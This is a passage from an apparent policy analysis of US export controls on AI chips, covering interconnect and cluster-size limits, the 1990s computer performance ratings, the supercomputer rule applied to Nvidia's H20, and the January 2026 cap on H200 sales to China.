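The ceiling would apply to Nvidia, AMD and anyone else who needs a US licence to export chips, but it would not slow Huawei's chips in China. Its effect on other users depends on which countries it covers. Scientific simulations also need fast links, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that limits aimed at AI training could affect other workloads.

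### A cap on the number of linked chips

Regulators could limit how many chips share fast links without limiting the speed of those links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an adjustable cap on the number of interconnected chips, or on the total bandwidth between them. An export rule could apply such a cap to scale-up domains, for example by requiring a licence for any system that joins more than 16 chips with fast links.

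Such a cap would not have stopped DeepSeek, which trained V3 in domains of eight chips and used the ordinary network to connect them. Zuo and colleagues report that, for serving V3, each group of chips that generates answers contains 144 H800s in 18 separate servers. Unless the outer network is also limited, a cap on domain size mainly reduces how quickly an operator can answer each user. Slowing answers may still be useful to a government worried about high-speed AI agents, but it is a different aim from preventing large training runs.

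The rule would also have to define a fast link, and the difference between scale-up links and ordinary networking is shrinking. Zhao and colleagues want manufacturers to merge the two. Nvidia has announced network cards that give each chip 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) a second, the same as the H800's NVLink. If BIS defined a domain by the name of the technology, a company could use ordinary networking instead. BIS could set a speed threshold, but it would have to keep raising it to avoid controlling every new data centre.

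Domain size also depends on what the buyer does after delivery. A Chinese company could buy several eight-chip boards and try to connect them with extra switches. Nvidia can make this difficult because NVLink works only with compatible switches and software, but the seller of a chip designed for an open standard has less control. UALink, which a large industry group ratified in 2025, is one such standard for connecting accelerators. *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026) notes that UALink also covers the switches.

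A cap of eight would currently change little for China, because H20s and H200s mostly come on boards of eight and the January 2026 rule keeps a presumption of denial for the faster chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The cap would cost American companies more if BIS applied it to the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where cloud providers want those racks for commercial services.

### Chips that work only in fixed sets

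A stricter proposal would let a chip communicate quickly with a fixed group of other chips and only very slowly with everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits the idea to Kulp and colleagues, and suggests a limit that would make large training runs take 100 times as long. Users could still run trained models, because text answers need very little bandwidth.

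In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked the public for ways to keep chips from "being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train powerful models (*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024). The site rebuilding.tech proposes fixed sets as another possible condition of export, but Ansari found that no such restriction existed yet.

In one version of this limit, each chip would store a digital identity and a list of the chips it may connect to, and would check the list before opening a fast link. The limit would also have to cover the PCIe port, because otherwise a buyer could connect sets of chips through their network cards, as DeepSeek did with its servers.

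We can estimate how slow the connection between sets of chips would need to be, using the example of 2,048 H100s in 32 sets of 64. The chips train a 70-billion-parameter model with 8 million tokens per step at 40% utilisation. Each set has a full copy of the model, and the sets combine their gradients after every step.

calculation per step = 6 × 70 billion × 8 million ÷ (2,048 × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 4.1 seconds

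Each set must send about 270 gigabytes per step. At 65 gigabytes a second per set, the exchange takes about as long as the calculation, and the chips can do much of both at once. To make each step take 100 times as long, the limit would have to be about 0.66 gigabytes a second per set, or 10 megabytes a second per chip, which is roughly one five-thousandth of what an H100's network card can send. By comparison, the 2022 rule led Nvidia to cut NVLink's bandwidth by a little more than half.

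The same numbers show a weakness in a US reporting requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to Ansari, it applied to large clusters with more than 100 gigabits a second of networking. In this example, about 8 gigabits a second per chip would be enough for training, so a developer could have stayed below that threshold and lost little speed.

Restricting chips to fixed sets with very slow outside connections still leaves a serious loophole. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each set train by itself for many steps before the results are combined. If the sets in the example combined their results every 100 steps, they would spend about 410 seconds calculating and 410 seconds exchanging data, so training would take twice as long instead of 100 times as long. With 500 steps between exchanges, it would take only 1.2 times as long. The model is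 usually somewhat worse for the same amount of calculation, especially with many sets, but developers can partly compensate with more training.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will become less useful as distributed training methods improve, and recommends them only alongside measures that track or limit total compute. Researchers are still developing these methods. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites a 2025 version of DiLoCo that exchanges data while computing and a 2026 version designed to handle failures better.

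A limit on scale-up domain size is harder to work around when the permitted domain is smaller. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 1.1 terabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a domain of eight H100s. Several domains would have to split the model between them and exchange data much more often than if each held a full copy. The same eight chips could easily run the trained model, which takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

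Eight H100s do not have enough memory to hold a model as big as DeepSeek-V3, even for inference. A regulator would have to choose a domain size limit that allows the models customers want to run and prevents the training runs it worries about. The right limit would change as models and memory grew.

Fixed sets would also make maintenance harder. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, a set of 64 chips would have about 11 interruptions a year. Not all of these would come from broken accelerators, but each broken accelerator would need a replacement that could connect to the other 63, presumably with the manufacturer's approval. Loading models would also be slow, taking 25 minutes for a one-terabyte model at 0.66 gigabytes a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a physical switch that would periodically allow full-speed transfers,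 perhaps once every 48 hours.

Nvidia would have to build all this into chips that the buyer would physically possess. Ansari argues that governance hardware should show evidence of tampering but need not be unbreakable, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. That seems reasonable for a treaty with regular inspections. It would help less with ordinary exports to China, where American officials have little chance to inspect the chips. Chinese customers may also not want chips with this hardware. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security risks in the H20, including the possibility of remote shutdown.

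Huawei has no reason to build such a lock into its own chips unless the Chinese government requires it, for example under an international agreement.

### Switch chips, transceivers and link designs

All the measures above apply to accelerators or to systems built around them. The United States could also restrict the parts that connect accelerators. This might affect Huawei too, because its CloudMatrix 384 depends on switches and optical transceivers.

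The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has so far not applied its AI chip rules to networking. In 2023 an exporter asked about parts for a router or switch that met the 3A090 limits. BIS answered that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that even a switch meeting the computer criteria would be outside 4A090.

A control on switch chips would need to distinguish AI clusters from ordinary data centres, which often use the same Ethernet switches. A limit on total switching speed would also affect phone companies and websites. A narrower rule could cover only switches for links between accelerators, such as Nvidia's NVLink switches. This rule would be fairly easy to enforce because few companies sell them, and it could help BIS enforce a cap on domain size. But Chinese buyers could use Ethernet instead, and Huawei designs its own switches.

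TSMC would need a US licence to make Huawei's switch chips, as it does for Ascend dies. Chinese factories can make the switch chips, but if these need an advanced process, they may compete with Ascend dies for the same scarce wafers.

Restricting sales of finished transceivers to China would achieve little, because two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the world's largest suppliers. BIS could instead restrict the signal-processing chips and lasers inside transceivers, many of which come from American companies such as Broadcom, Marvell and Lumentum. But the same parts go into the large numbers of transceivers that Chinese companies sell to American data centres, so BIS would have to allow sales of parts for those transceivers and check that the factories did not pass any on to Huawei. China could also respond by withholding finished transceivers.

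A CloudMatrix uses 18 optical transceivers per accelerator, so Huawei would need nearly 11 million transceivers to put 600,000 910Cs into these systems in a year. Smuggling enough lasers for millions of transceivers would be harder to hide than smuggling a few thousand lasers, although Chinese manufacturers are working on their own components.

Link designs are even harder to control. US export rules generally do not cover published technology, including open standards. BIS could restrict unpublished designs, such as those for the circuits that send data over a cable at very high speed, but Huawei already has a working design for its own interconnect, Unified Bus.

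If transceivers did become scarce, Huawei could connect its chips in smaller groups, like the groups of eight GPUs DeepSeek used to train V3. It could limit the fast links to chips in the same server or rack, connect those chips with copper cables, and use fewer optical connections between groups. It would lose much of the CloudMatrix's advantage in serving very large models quickly but have just as many accelerators.

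## Limits on whole computers and clusters

American officials limited exports of whole computers long before they limited AI chips. From 1991 they gave each computer a single performance rating, which reflected how many processors it had and how well they were connected. By the end of the decade, buyers could get around the limits by connecting cheap computers themselves. A newer rule, in force since October 2022, applies to the finished cluster. The government used it in April 2025 as grounds for restricting the H20.

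### The rating system of the 1990s

The Commerce Department called its 1991 measure composite theoretical performance (CTP) and expressed it in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) contains a late version of the calculation. The exporter worked out each processor's speed and adjusted it for word length, the number of bits in each operation:

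theoretical performance = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit one as two-thirds and an 8-bit one as five-twelfths. The exporter then ranked the processors from fastest to slowest and added them up, counting a smaller share of those further down the list. For processors with separate memories, joined by links of at least 20 megabytes a second, the shares were:

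| Processor's place in the ranking | Share counted |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100% |
| 2nd to 32nd | 75% |
| 33rd to 64th | 60% |
| 65th to 256th | 45% |
| 257th onwards | 30% |

Take a machine with 1,000 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each:

1,000 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 192 × 0.45 + 744 × 0.30) ≈ 353,000 MTOPS

That is 35% of the simple total. Slower links reduced most processors' shares proportionally, so with links of 10 megabytes a second the same machine would rate about 181,000. CTP roughly accounted for slow connections and for falling utilisation in large machines, while TPP accounts for neither.

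But the exporter rated only the machine it was shipping. The formula combined processors only if they shared memory or ran on hardware that the manufacturer had specially designed to make them work together. Someone could therefore buy a hundred personal computers, each with a low rating, and connect them after delivery.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence for computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more, and civilian buyers needed one for computers above 7,000 MTOPS.

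The administration relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, which concluded that fast computers were becoming impossible to control. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study lacked empirical evidence for this. According to GAO testimony on *Export Controls* that year, tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. GAO also found that manufacturers' records of their customers were incomplete and that civilian and military buyers in China were hard to tell apart.

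The higher thresholds left few sales for officials to examine closely. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved exports of 4,092 high-performance computers to sensitive countries, 1,924 of them to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence, according to GAO's *Computer Export Controls*.

GAO had become more pessimistic by December 2000. Its *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because it could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled computers. The licence threshold for tier 3 had risen to 28,000 MTOPS that August, but people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India.

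Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had estimated that connecting the computers added only 10–30% to their cost. The resulting clusters achieved up to a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore thought this would be less of a problem in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. A limit on single machines still had some value because some military jobs could not be divided among separate computers or needed answers faster than a cluster could produce them.

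The administration had set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS because it expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. In January 2002 President Bush raised the threshold again, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes. This time the administration cited clusters as a reason to loosen the rules, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. GAO again found the increase poorly justified.

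GAO's 2000 report also listed 12 ideas for fixing the system. Commerce's advisers had considered three of them: counting processors, measuring power use and running a standard benchmark. None of the three would have solved the clustering problem. Other experts suggested controlling network equipment, monitoring computers remotely or rating each machine by the most processors it could hold. GAO did not assess whether any of these would work.

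### Adjusted peak performance

In 2006 the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). The new measure counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more and applied one of two weights:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The supercomputers that worried the Pentagon most used specialised hardware called vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The new threshold was 0.75, which a vector machine reached at 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

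The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that CTP could not keep up with new designs and that it treated cheap clusters too much like specialised machines. The Bureau chose a higher limit, 0.75, partly because clusters in China, built from ordinary parts, already offered comparable performance.

Congress had required the President to assess the military uses of any computers freed from control. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that he had not done this adequately. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence. Defense officials told GAO that a full assessment would take too much time and money. The threshold kept rising, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign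 National Review* (2016) raised it again.

The 2006 formula left out calculations on short numbers because counting them exaggerated a computer's value for scientific work, sometimes by a factor of two. Entry 4A003 still uses the formula, so it counts little of an AI chip's performance.

This history shows the risk of measuring one machine at a time, but AI chips have far fewer suppliers than the clusters of that period did. In 2000 the parts of a cluster were ordinary computers and network cards, which companies all over the world sold. In 2024 a Chinese buyer of 100,000 H20s depended on one company, Nvidia, which in turn depended on a few factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The US government therefore has much more power over the supply of AI chips than it had over the supply of personal computers.

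### The supercomputer rule

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published its first per-chip thresholds, it also restricted exports of less powerful products for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". It defines a supercomputer as a system whose chips have a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Its example is a floor of 6,400 square feet with racks 6.5 feet tall, which has room for 400 racks measuring 4 feet by 4 feet if they stand side by side. The space may also include adjacent storeys and empty floor between racks.

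The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires exporters to get a licence for a listed product if they know someone will use it to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The list includes many ordinary computers and network products, as well as chips under entry 3A991, which covers the H20. BIS presumes it will refuse most applications for China, but it decides case by case when an unrestricted foreign product does the same job.

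Unlike the thresholds in 3A090, this rule adds up the performance of every chip in the system, including chips from other suppliers. A chip that can be exported without a licence for a small cluster needs one for a large cluster. The rule also covers parts of parts, such as a chip in a server that goes into a supercomputer.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered questions from exporters, including whether the type of connection mattered in a note describing a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" processor cores. BIS replied that the note was only a general description and added no requirement. It had in mind cores in the same location, joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers linked over long distances through the internet would not count. BIS did not say how it would treat two nearby buildings joined by private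 fibre.

Another exporter pointed out that a customer could install a legal cluster and later enlarge it with parts from another supplier. To be safe, the exporter might need a signed statement from every computer user in China for every sale, so it asked for a public list of known supercomputers instead. BIS promised to keep adding supercomputer operators to the Entity List, but told exporters to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business. It encouraged exporters to get end-user statements but did not expect them to get one from every user.

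A third complained that the limit was easy to reach, and that even a standard laptop could need a licence if someone used it in a supercomputer. BIS answered that the definition was clear. Its answer on data storage was less clear, because it first said that stand-alone storage equipment was not a component of a supercomputer and then treated some of that equipment as a component.

The limit also depends on how densely the operator packs the chips, because it is set at 200 petaflops within any 41,600 cubic feet. An operator who spreads the racks far enough apart can add chips indefinitely without reaching it. This would require longer cables and a bigger building, but the chips could still work together.

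### How many H20s make a supercomputer?

In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that Nvidia's pending H20 sales probably broke the supercomputer rule. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 1.33 million chips.

IFP used a speed of 74 trillion operations a second for the H20 at 32 bits:

200,000 trillion ÷ 74 trillion ≈ 2,703 chips

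With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, the chips would fill 85 racks. IFP arranged the racks in two rows with ordinary aisles around them, which would occupy 19 × 115 × 7 = 15,295 cubic feet, well under half the permitted volume. The three companies would need at least 494 clusters to keep each one below the limit.

But the 74 trillion figure is for TF32, an Nvidia format that stores numbers in 32 bits and rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. BIS's definition uses the term "single-precision (32-bit)", which usually means ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for which IFP also lists a speed of 44 trillion. The next table repeats IFP's calculation with this lower speed.

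| | 74 trillion (TF32) | 44 trillion (ordinary 32-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| H20s needed to reach the limit | 2,703 | 4,546 |
| Servers | 338 | 569 |
| Racks | 85 | 143 |
| Volume with IFP's layout (cubic feet) | 15,300 | 25,500 |
| Clusters needed to keep 1.33 million chips below the limit | 494 | 294 |

Even if "single precision" means only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and excludes TF32, the three companies would have to split the order into nearly 300 separate clusters to stay under the limit, and companies usually prefer larger ones. This stricter meaning does make the limit easier to avoid by spacing out the chips. At IFP's density, about 7,350 H20s fit in 41,600 cubic feet. If the operator put two servers in each rack instead of four, about 3,700 would fit. Their combined speed would be 272 petaflops in TF32, which is over the limit, but only 162 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

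The choice of format matters much more for other Nvidia chips. An H100 performs about 495 trillion operations a second in TF32 and 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so it takes 400 H100s to make a supercomputer under the first format and 3,000 under the second. The gap is smaller for the H20 because Nvidia disabled most of its matrix arithmetic, which TF32 uses.

IFP also thought that the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 probably broke the rule. The cluster had 2,048 H800s, which have the same 32-bit speeds as the H100. Its peak was 1,014 petaflops in TF32, about five times the limit, and 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is under the limit.

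The evidence about Tencent is also weaker than it first appears. IFP calculated that training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, depending on utilisation. It thought Tencent had probably used more chips and finished sooner. At the other speed, Tencent could legally have used about 4,500 H20s, and training would have taken about five months at 40% utilisation. Tencent has not disclosed how long the training took. Its public instructions mention H20s for fine-tuning, the shorter stage after the main training run, but IFP cites an independent analysis that supports its view of the main run.

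Even so, Nvidia had good reason to ask questions. BIS's guidance lists "red flags" that an exporter must investigate before going ahead, and an order big enough for hundreds of supercomputers looks like one. IFP wanted BIS either to order Nvidia to investigate or to impose a licence requirement directly.

### The April 2025 letter

The government had already chosen the second option. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to send H20s to China and other D:5 countries, or to companies with headquarters there. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 15 April, and reported that officials were concerned the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China".

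IFP's editor's note states that the government had told Nvidia the exports violated the supercomputer rule. The filing describes only a risk, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not need to prove more. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a named company by letter, without first publishing a new rule, when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that a product will end up in a forbidden use.

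The letter turned a limit on clusters into another limit on chips. Under the supercomputer rule, Nvidia could sell 1,000 H20s to a Chinese hospital that had no larger system. After the letter, it needed a licence to sell the hospital even one. Officials no longer had to find out how each customer would arrange its racks, but the letter also stopped sales for small clusters that the original rule allowed.

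Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mostly for H20 stock and materials it no longer expected to use. In July 2025 it announced that the US government had promised to grant licences. The government issued the first ones in August, and officials said they expected it to receive at least 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October, and its finance chief said large orders had not materialised.

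The January 2026 policy, which opened case-by-case review for the H200, did not change the supercomputer paragraph. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to certify that no end-use control prohibits the sale. The H200 is not on the supercomputer list, because it belongs to entry 3A090 and already needs a licence for China. But many of the network products and spare parts used with it are on the list, and a customer with 3,000 H200s would have a supercomputer by either counting method. A company with permission to sell the chips could therefore need a separate licence for some of the equipment that connects them.

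### Reporting large clusters in the United States

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or owned a very large domestic cluster to report its location and total computing power, but did not limit its size. Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, the requirement applied to machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

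The same order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the threshold would take about 29 days to train such a model at 40% utilisation:

10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The order did not specify the bit length of the operations, and that makes a big difference to the number of chips:

| Chip | 16-bit operations | 8-bit operations | 4-bit operations |
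|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 | Not supported |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The largest American data centres were reaching this size by the end of 2024. The threshold was far higher than the one for Chinese supercomputers. Reaching it at 8 bits would take about 338,000 H20s, 125 times IFP's figure for a supercomputer.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It kept the 10²⁰ threshold but raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second. A standard H100 cluster, with 400-gigabit cards, would have met the new network condition, but an operator who chose 200-gigabit cards would not have had to report. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models or clusters.

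BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting scheme lapsed with it.

### Licensing clusters by size

The government could go further and require a licence for any site whose total computing capacity exceeds a set level, whatever chips the operator uses. This would close the gap that lets a buyer combine any number of chips that each fall below the per-chip thresholds. Such a licence would share many practical problems with international proposals to register large clusters.

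The first choice is the unit. Petaflops at 32 bits are a poor one, because AI developers do most of their work with shorter numbers. A chip that could only multiply 8-bit numbers would add nothing to the total, however many of them the operator bought. TPP avoids this problem and BIS already requires exporters to calculate it. In TPP, IFP's cluster of 2,703 H20s comes to:

2,703 × 2,368 ≈ 6.4 million

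That equals about 400 H100s, 160 of the GB200's Blackwell chips or 510 of Huawei's 910Cs. A cap at that level would allow one CloudMatrix 384 but not two. But the same 2,703 chips have as much memory bandwidth as 3,200 H100s, so a regulator worried about inference would need a second cap on total memory bandwidth.

A cap could also apply to the performance a cluster achieves in practice. In 2000 Commerce's advisers suggested that a standard benchmark might eventually work for very fast computers, but noted that changing the operating system would change the score. Computer companies told GAO that designers would find ways around any benchmark. The same problem arises in AI training, where Huawei raised utilisation on its own chips from 19% to 30%, largely by rewriting software. An operator could score below the cap with poor software and install better software afterwards. Officials can calculate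 peak performance from a purchase order, although it overstates what a cluster can do.

#### Splitting the chips between sites

A company can respond to a cap on cluster size by building more clusters, which would hardly hinder it in serving a finished model. A cluster of 2,700 H20s has about 260 terabytes of memory, enough for hundreds of copies of DeepSeek-V3. A cap would therefore restrict the H20 least in serving models, the work it is best at.

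Training across several sites is harder, but a private fibre connection may be enough. Suppose two clusters of 2,700 H20s train a 70-billion-parameter model together, with 8 million tokens in each step and 40% utilisation:

6 × 70 billion × 8 million ÷ (5,400 × 148 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 10.5 seconds per step

Each site has to send 140 gigabytes of corrections to the other at every step. Doing this while the chips are calculating requires about 107 gigabits a second in each direction, roughly a quarter of the capacity of one 400-gigabit optical line. If ten sites shared the same work, each step would take about 2.1 seconds and each site would need nearly 1,000 gigabits a second, or three such lines. Delays between distant cities and failures at any one site would reduce utilisation somewhat.

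A licensing rule could deal with this by adding up the performance of all the sites that one company controls, or of all those joined by fast private connections. The first option turns a limit on clusters into a limit on the company's total supply. The second requires officials to know about the connections, which the company may rent from a telephone operator and change at any time.

#### Checking what the buyer has built

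A manufacturer knows how many chips it has sold to a customer but not how many end up in one place. IFP suggested that Nvidia ask its Chinese customers to account for every legally acquired chip and report the total petaflops and volume of each cluster. Inspectors could visit during construction and return at random afterwards. IFP pointed to a US programme for trusted data centres that required applicants to accept visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security had created it to ease exports to countries that did not raise national security concerns, so operators had a commercial reason to cooperate.

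Inspections in China would be much more difficult. Until June 1998, China resisted American visits to check high-performance computers after delivery. Under the agreement that followed, US officials could ask to see some of the machines, with substantial limits. During a visit, they could confirm where a computer was but not how it was used.

The old computer controls included one safeguard against later upgrades. The Bureau of Industry and Security still asks for a security plan signed by the user when a company applies to export a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country, and for another plan when the company wants to export parts to upgrade an existing computer. This helps only if the parts need a licence and the supplier applies for it.

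IFP also recommends software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal. The estimate would be accurate enough to show which country a chip is in and could expose smuggling, but it would not show whether a building held 2,700 chips or 27,000. Power use would also do little to reveal clusters near the supercomputer limit, because 2,703 H20s draw only about 1.1 megawatts, not counting the servers and cooling. At the American reporting threshold, 51,000 H100s would draw about 35 megawatts, which is much harder to hide.

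For these reasons, a cap is easier to enforce on a few very large clusters than on thousands of small ones. It would also work better in countries where operators want more American chips, because the US government can refuse the next shipment if an operator breaks the terms.

#### Clusters without American parts

The supercomputer rule covers only products that fall under US export law. A matching foreign direct product rule extends this to foreign-made parts for Chinese supercomputers if the manufacturer used certain US technology or equipment. In principle, this could cover Ascend chips made in a Chinese factory with American machines, though BIS could hardly enforce it there.

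The rule has more effect on systems that combine American and foreign parts. An American company that knowingly supplies listed network cards for a large Ascend cluster in China needs a licence, because BIS counts the capacity of the whole system, not just the American share. But Huawei designs its own accelerators, server processors and switches for the CloudMatrix, so its customers have few reasons to order those cards.

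## Caps on the total quantity of computing power

A buyer barred from building one large cluster can build several smaller ones, so two US policies have tried to limit the total computing power a country can buy. The diffusion framework of January 2025 gave most countries a fixed allowance of total processing performance (TPP), but the Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned it before companies had to comply. A January 2026 rule lets China buy up to half as many of each eligible chip as American customers have bought. So far, the Chinese government has restricted purchases of those chips far more than the American cap has.

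### The diffusion framework's allowances

The framework extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, and for computers containing them, to the whole world, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Eighteen close allies could go on buying almost freely, and China and the other D:5 countries still faced presumed denial. About 120 countries fell in between, including India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia. Each received an allocation of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, after which BIS would refuse further applications:

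790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, needed no licence and did not count against the country's allocation. Companies that accepted security conditions could also apply for a separate, much larger allowance in each country that was also outside the country's allocation.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In GB200 Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 670 |
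| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 19,750 |
| Approved company, per country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 127,000 |

Because the limits were in TPP, a country that switched to faster chips could buy fewer of them. The caps therefore limited aggregate performance, which a per-chip threshold does not, but they counted only chips that a per-chip threshold already covered. The H20 is outside 3A090, so a buyer in Malaysia could have ordered 100,000 of them without using any of the country's allocation.

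The small-order exemption was meant for universities, hospitals and similar buyers, but smugglers could also have used it to evade the country caps. Ten convincing shell companies that each bought the maximum for three years would have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than a country's entire allocation.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce them, so the allocations never restricted a shipment. The announcement followed protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster.

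### What the January 2026 rule allows

Under the January 2026 rule, which concerns China itself, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to qualify for case-by-case review. The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

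The lenient review applies only to exports from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from other countries and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States for the required laboratory tests. A proclamation issued the day after BIS announced the rule put a 25% import tariff on the H200 and MI325X. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Egan and Sanders at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that this detour lets the government collect a fee on exports, which the US Constitution does not allow it to tax directly.

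The rule's only limit on quantity is the 50% cap. Applicants must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and that military users will not get the chips or remote access to them. They must list any remote users from China and seven other places.

### How the 50% cap works

For the chip named in the application, the regulation caps the total TPP exported to China and Macau at half the total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American total covers shipments from the chip's commercial launch in the United States until the date of the application. Every unit of a given product has the same TPP, so in practice the number of chips exported can be at most half the number shipped to those American customers.

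Suppose two chips qualify. Product A has a TPP of 15,000 and product B has a TPP of 20,000.

| Product | Bought in the US since launch | Cap for China | Cap in TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 7.5 billion |
| B | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 billion |
| Both | 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 9.5 billion |

Once China has received 500,000 of chip A, sales of A to China have to stop, but sales of chip B can continue. If Americans then buy 400,000 of a third eligible chip with a TPP of 18,000, China can have another 200,000 chips, or 3.6 billion TPP. The rule does not reduce the caps for A and B to make room. China's total can therefore keep rising as long as Americans buy eligible chips.

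A single 50% cap on all eligible chips together would give the same total of 9.5 billion in the example, but Nvidia could fill the whole amount with whichever chip Chinese customers preferred. The separate caps prevent this. They also rule out a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

The cap is also cumulative, with no annual limit. American companies bought most of their H200s in 2024 and early 2025 and then moved on to Blackwell. China could buy its full share in a single year when American companies might buy hardly any.

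The rule is unclear on two points. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its summary that the rule covers chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule was published, but the amended regulations do not repeat that condition. A later chip might qualify once it is sold in the United States. The regulations also do not specify whether an applicant should count only its own exports or every seller's. Counting every seller's exports fits the rule's purpose better, but a server maker cannot know how many H200s its competitors have shipped.

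The cap is a condition for lenient review and does not forbid larger sales. Applications that exceed it go back to a presumption of denial, but officials can still approve them. CNAS therefore describes the rule as a statement of current policy that the administration can change or exceed at any time.

### Estimates of the cap

In January 2026 CNAS estimated how many chips the cap would allow. It started from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) sold by the end of 2025 and assumed that 2 million were H200s. It also assumed that 85% of these went to American customers:

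2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

AMD had sold MI325X chips with the computing power of about 97,000 H200s. By the same method, this adds roughly 41,000 H200-equivalents, bringing CNAS's total to nearly 900,000. If the administration approved every newly eligible chip, including the H100 and other AMD models, the total would rise to 2.3 million. CNAS thought this less likely because the government would collect its 25% only on the H200 and MI325X.

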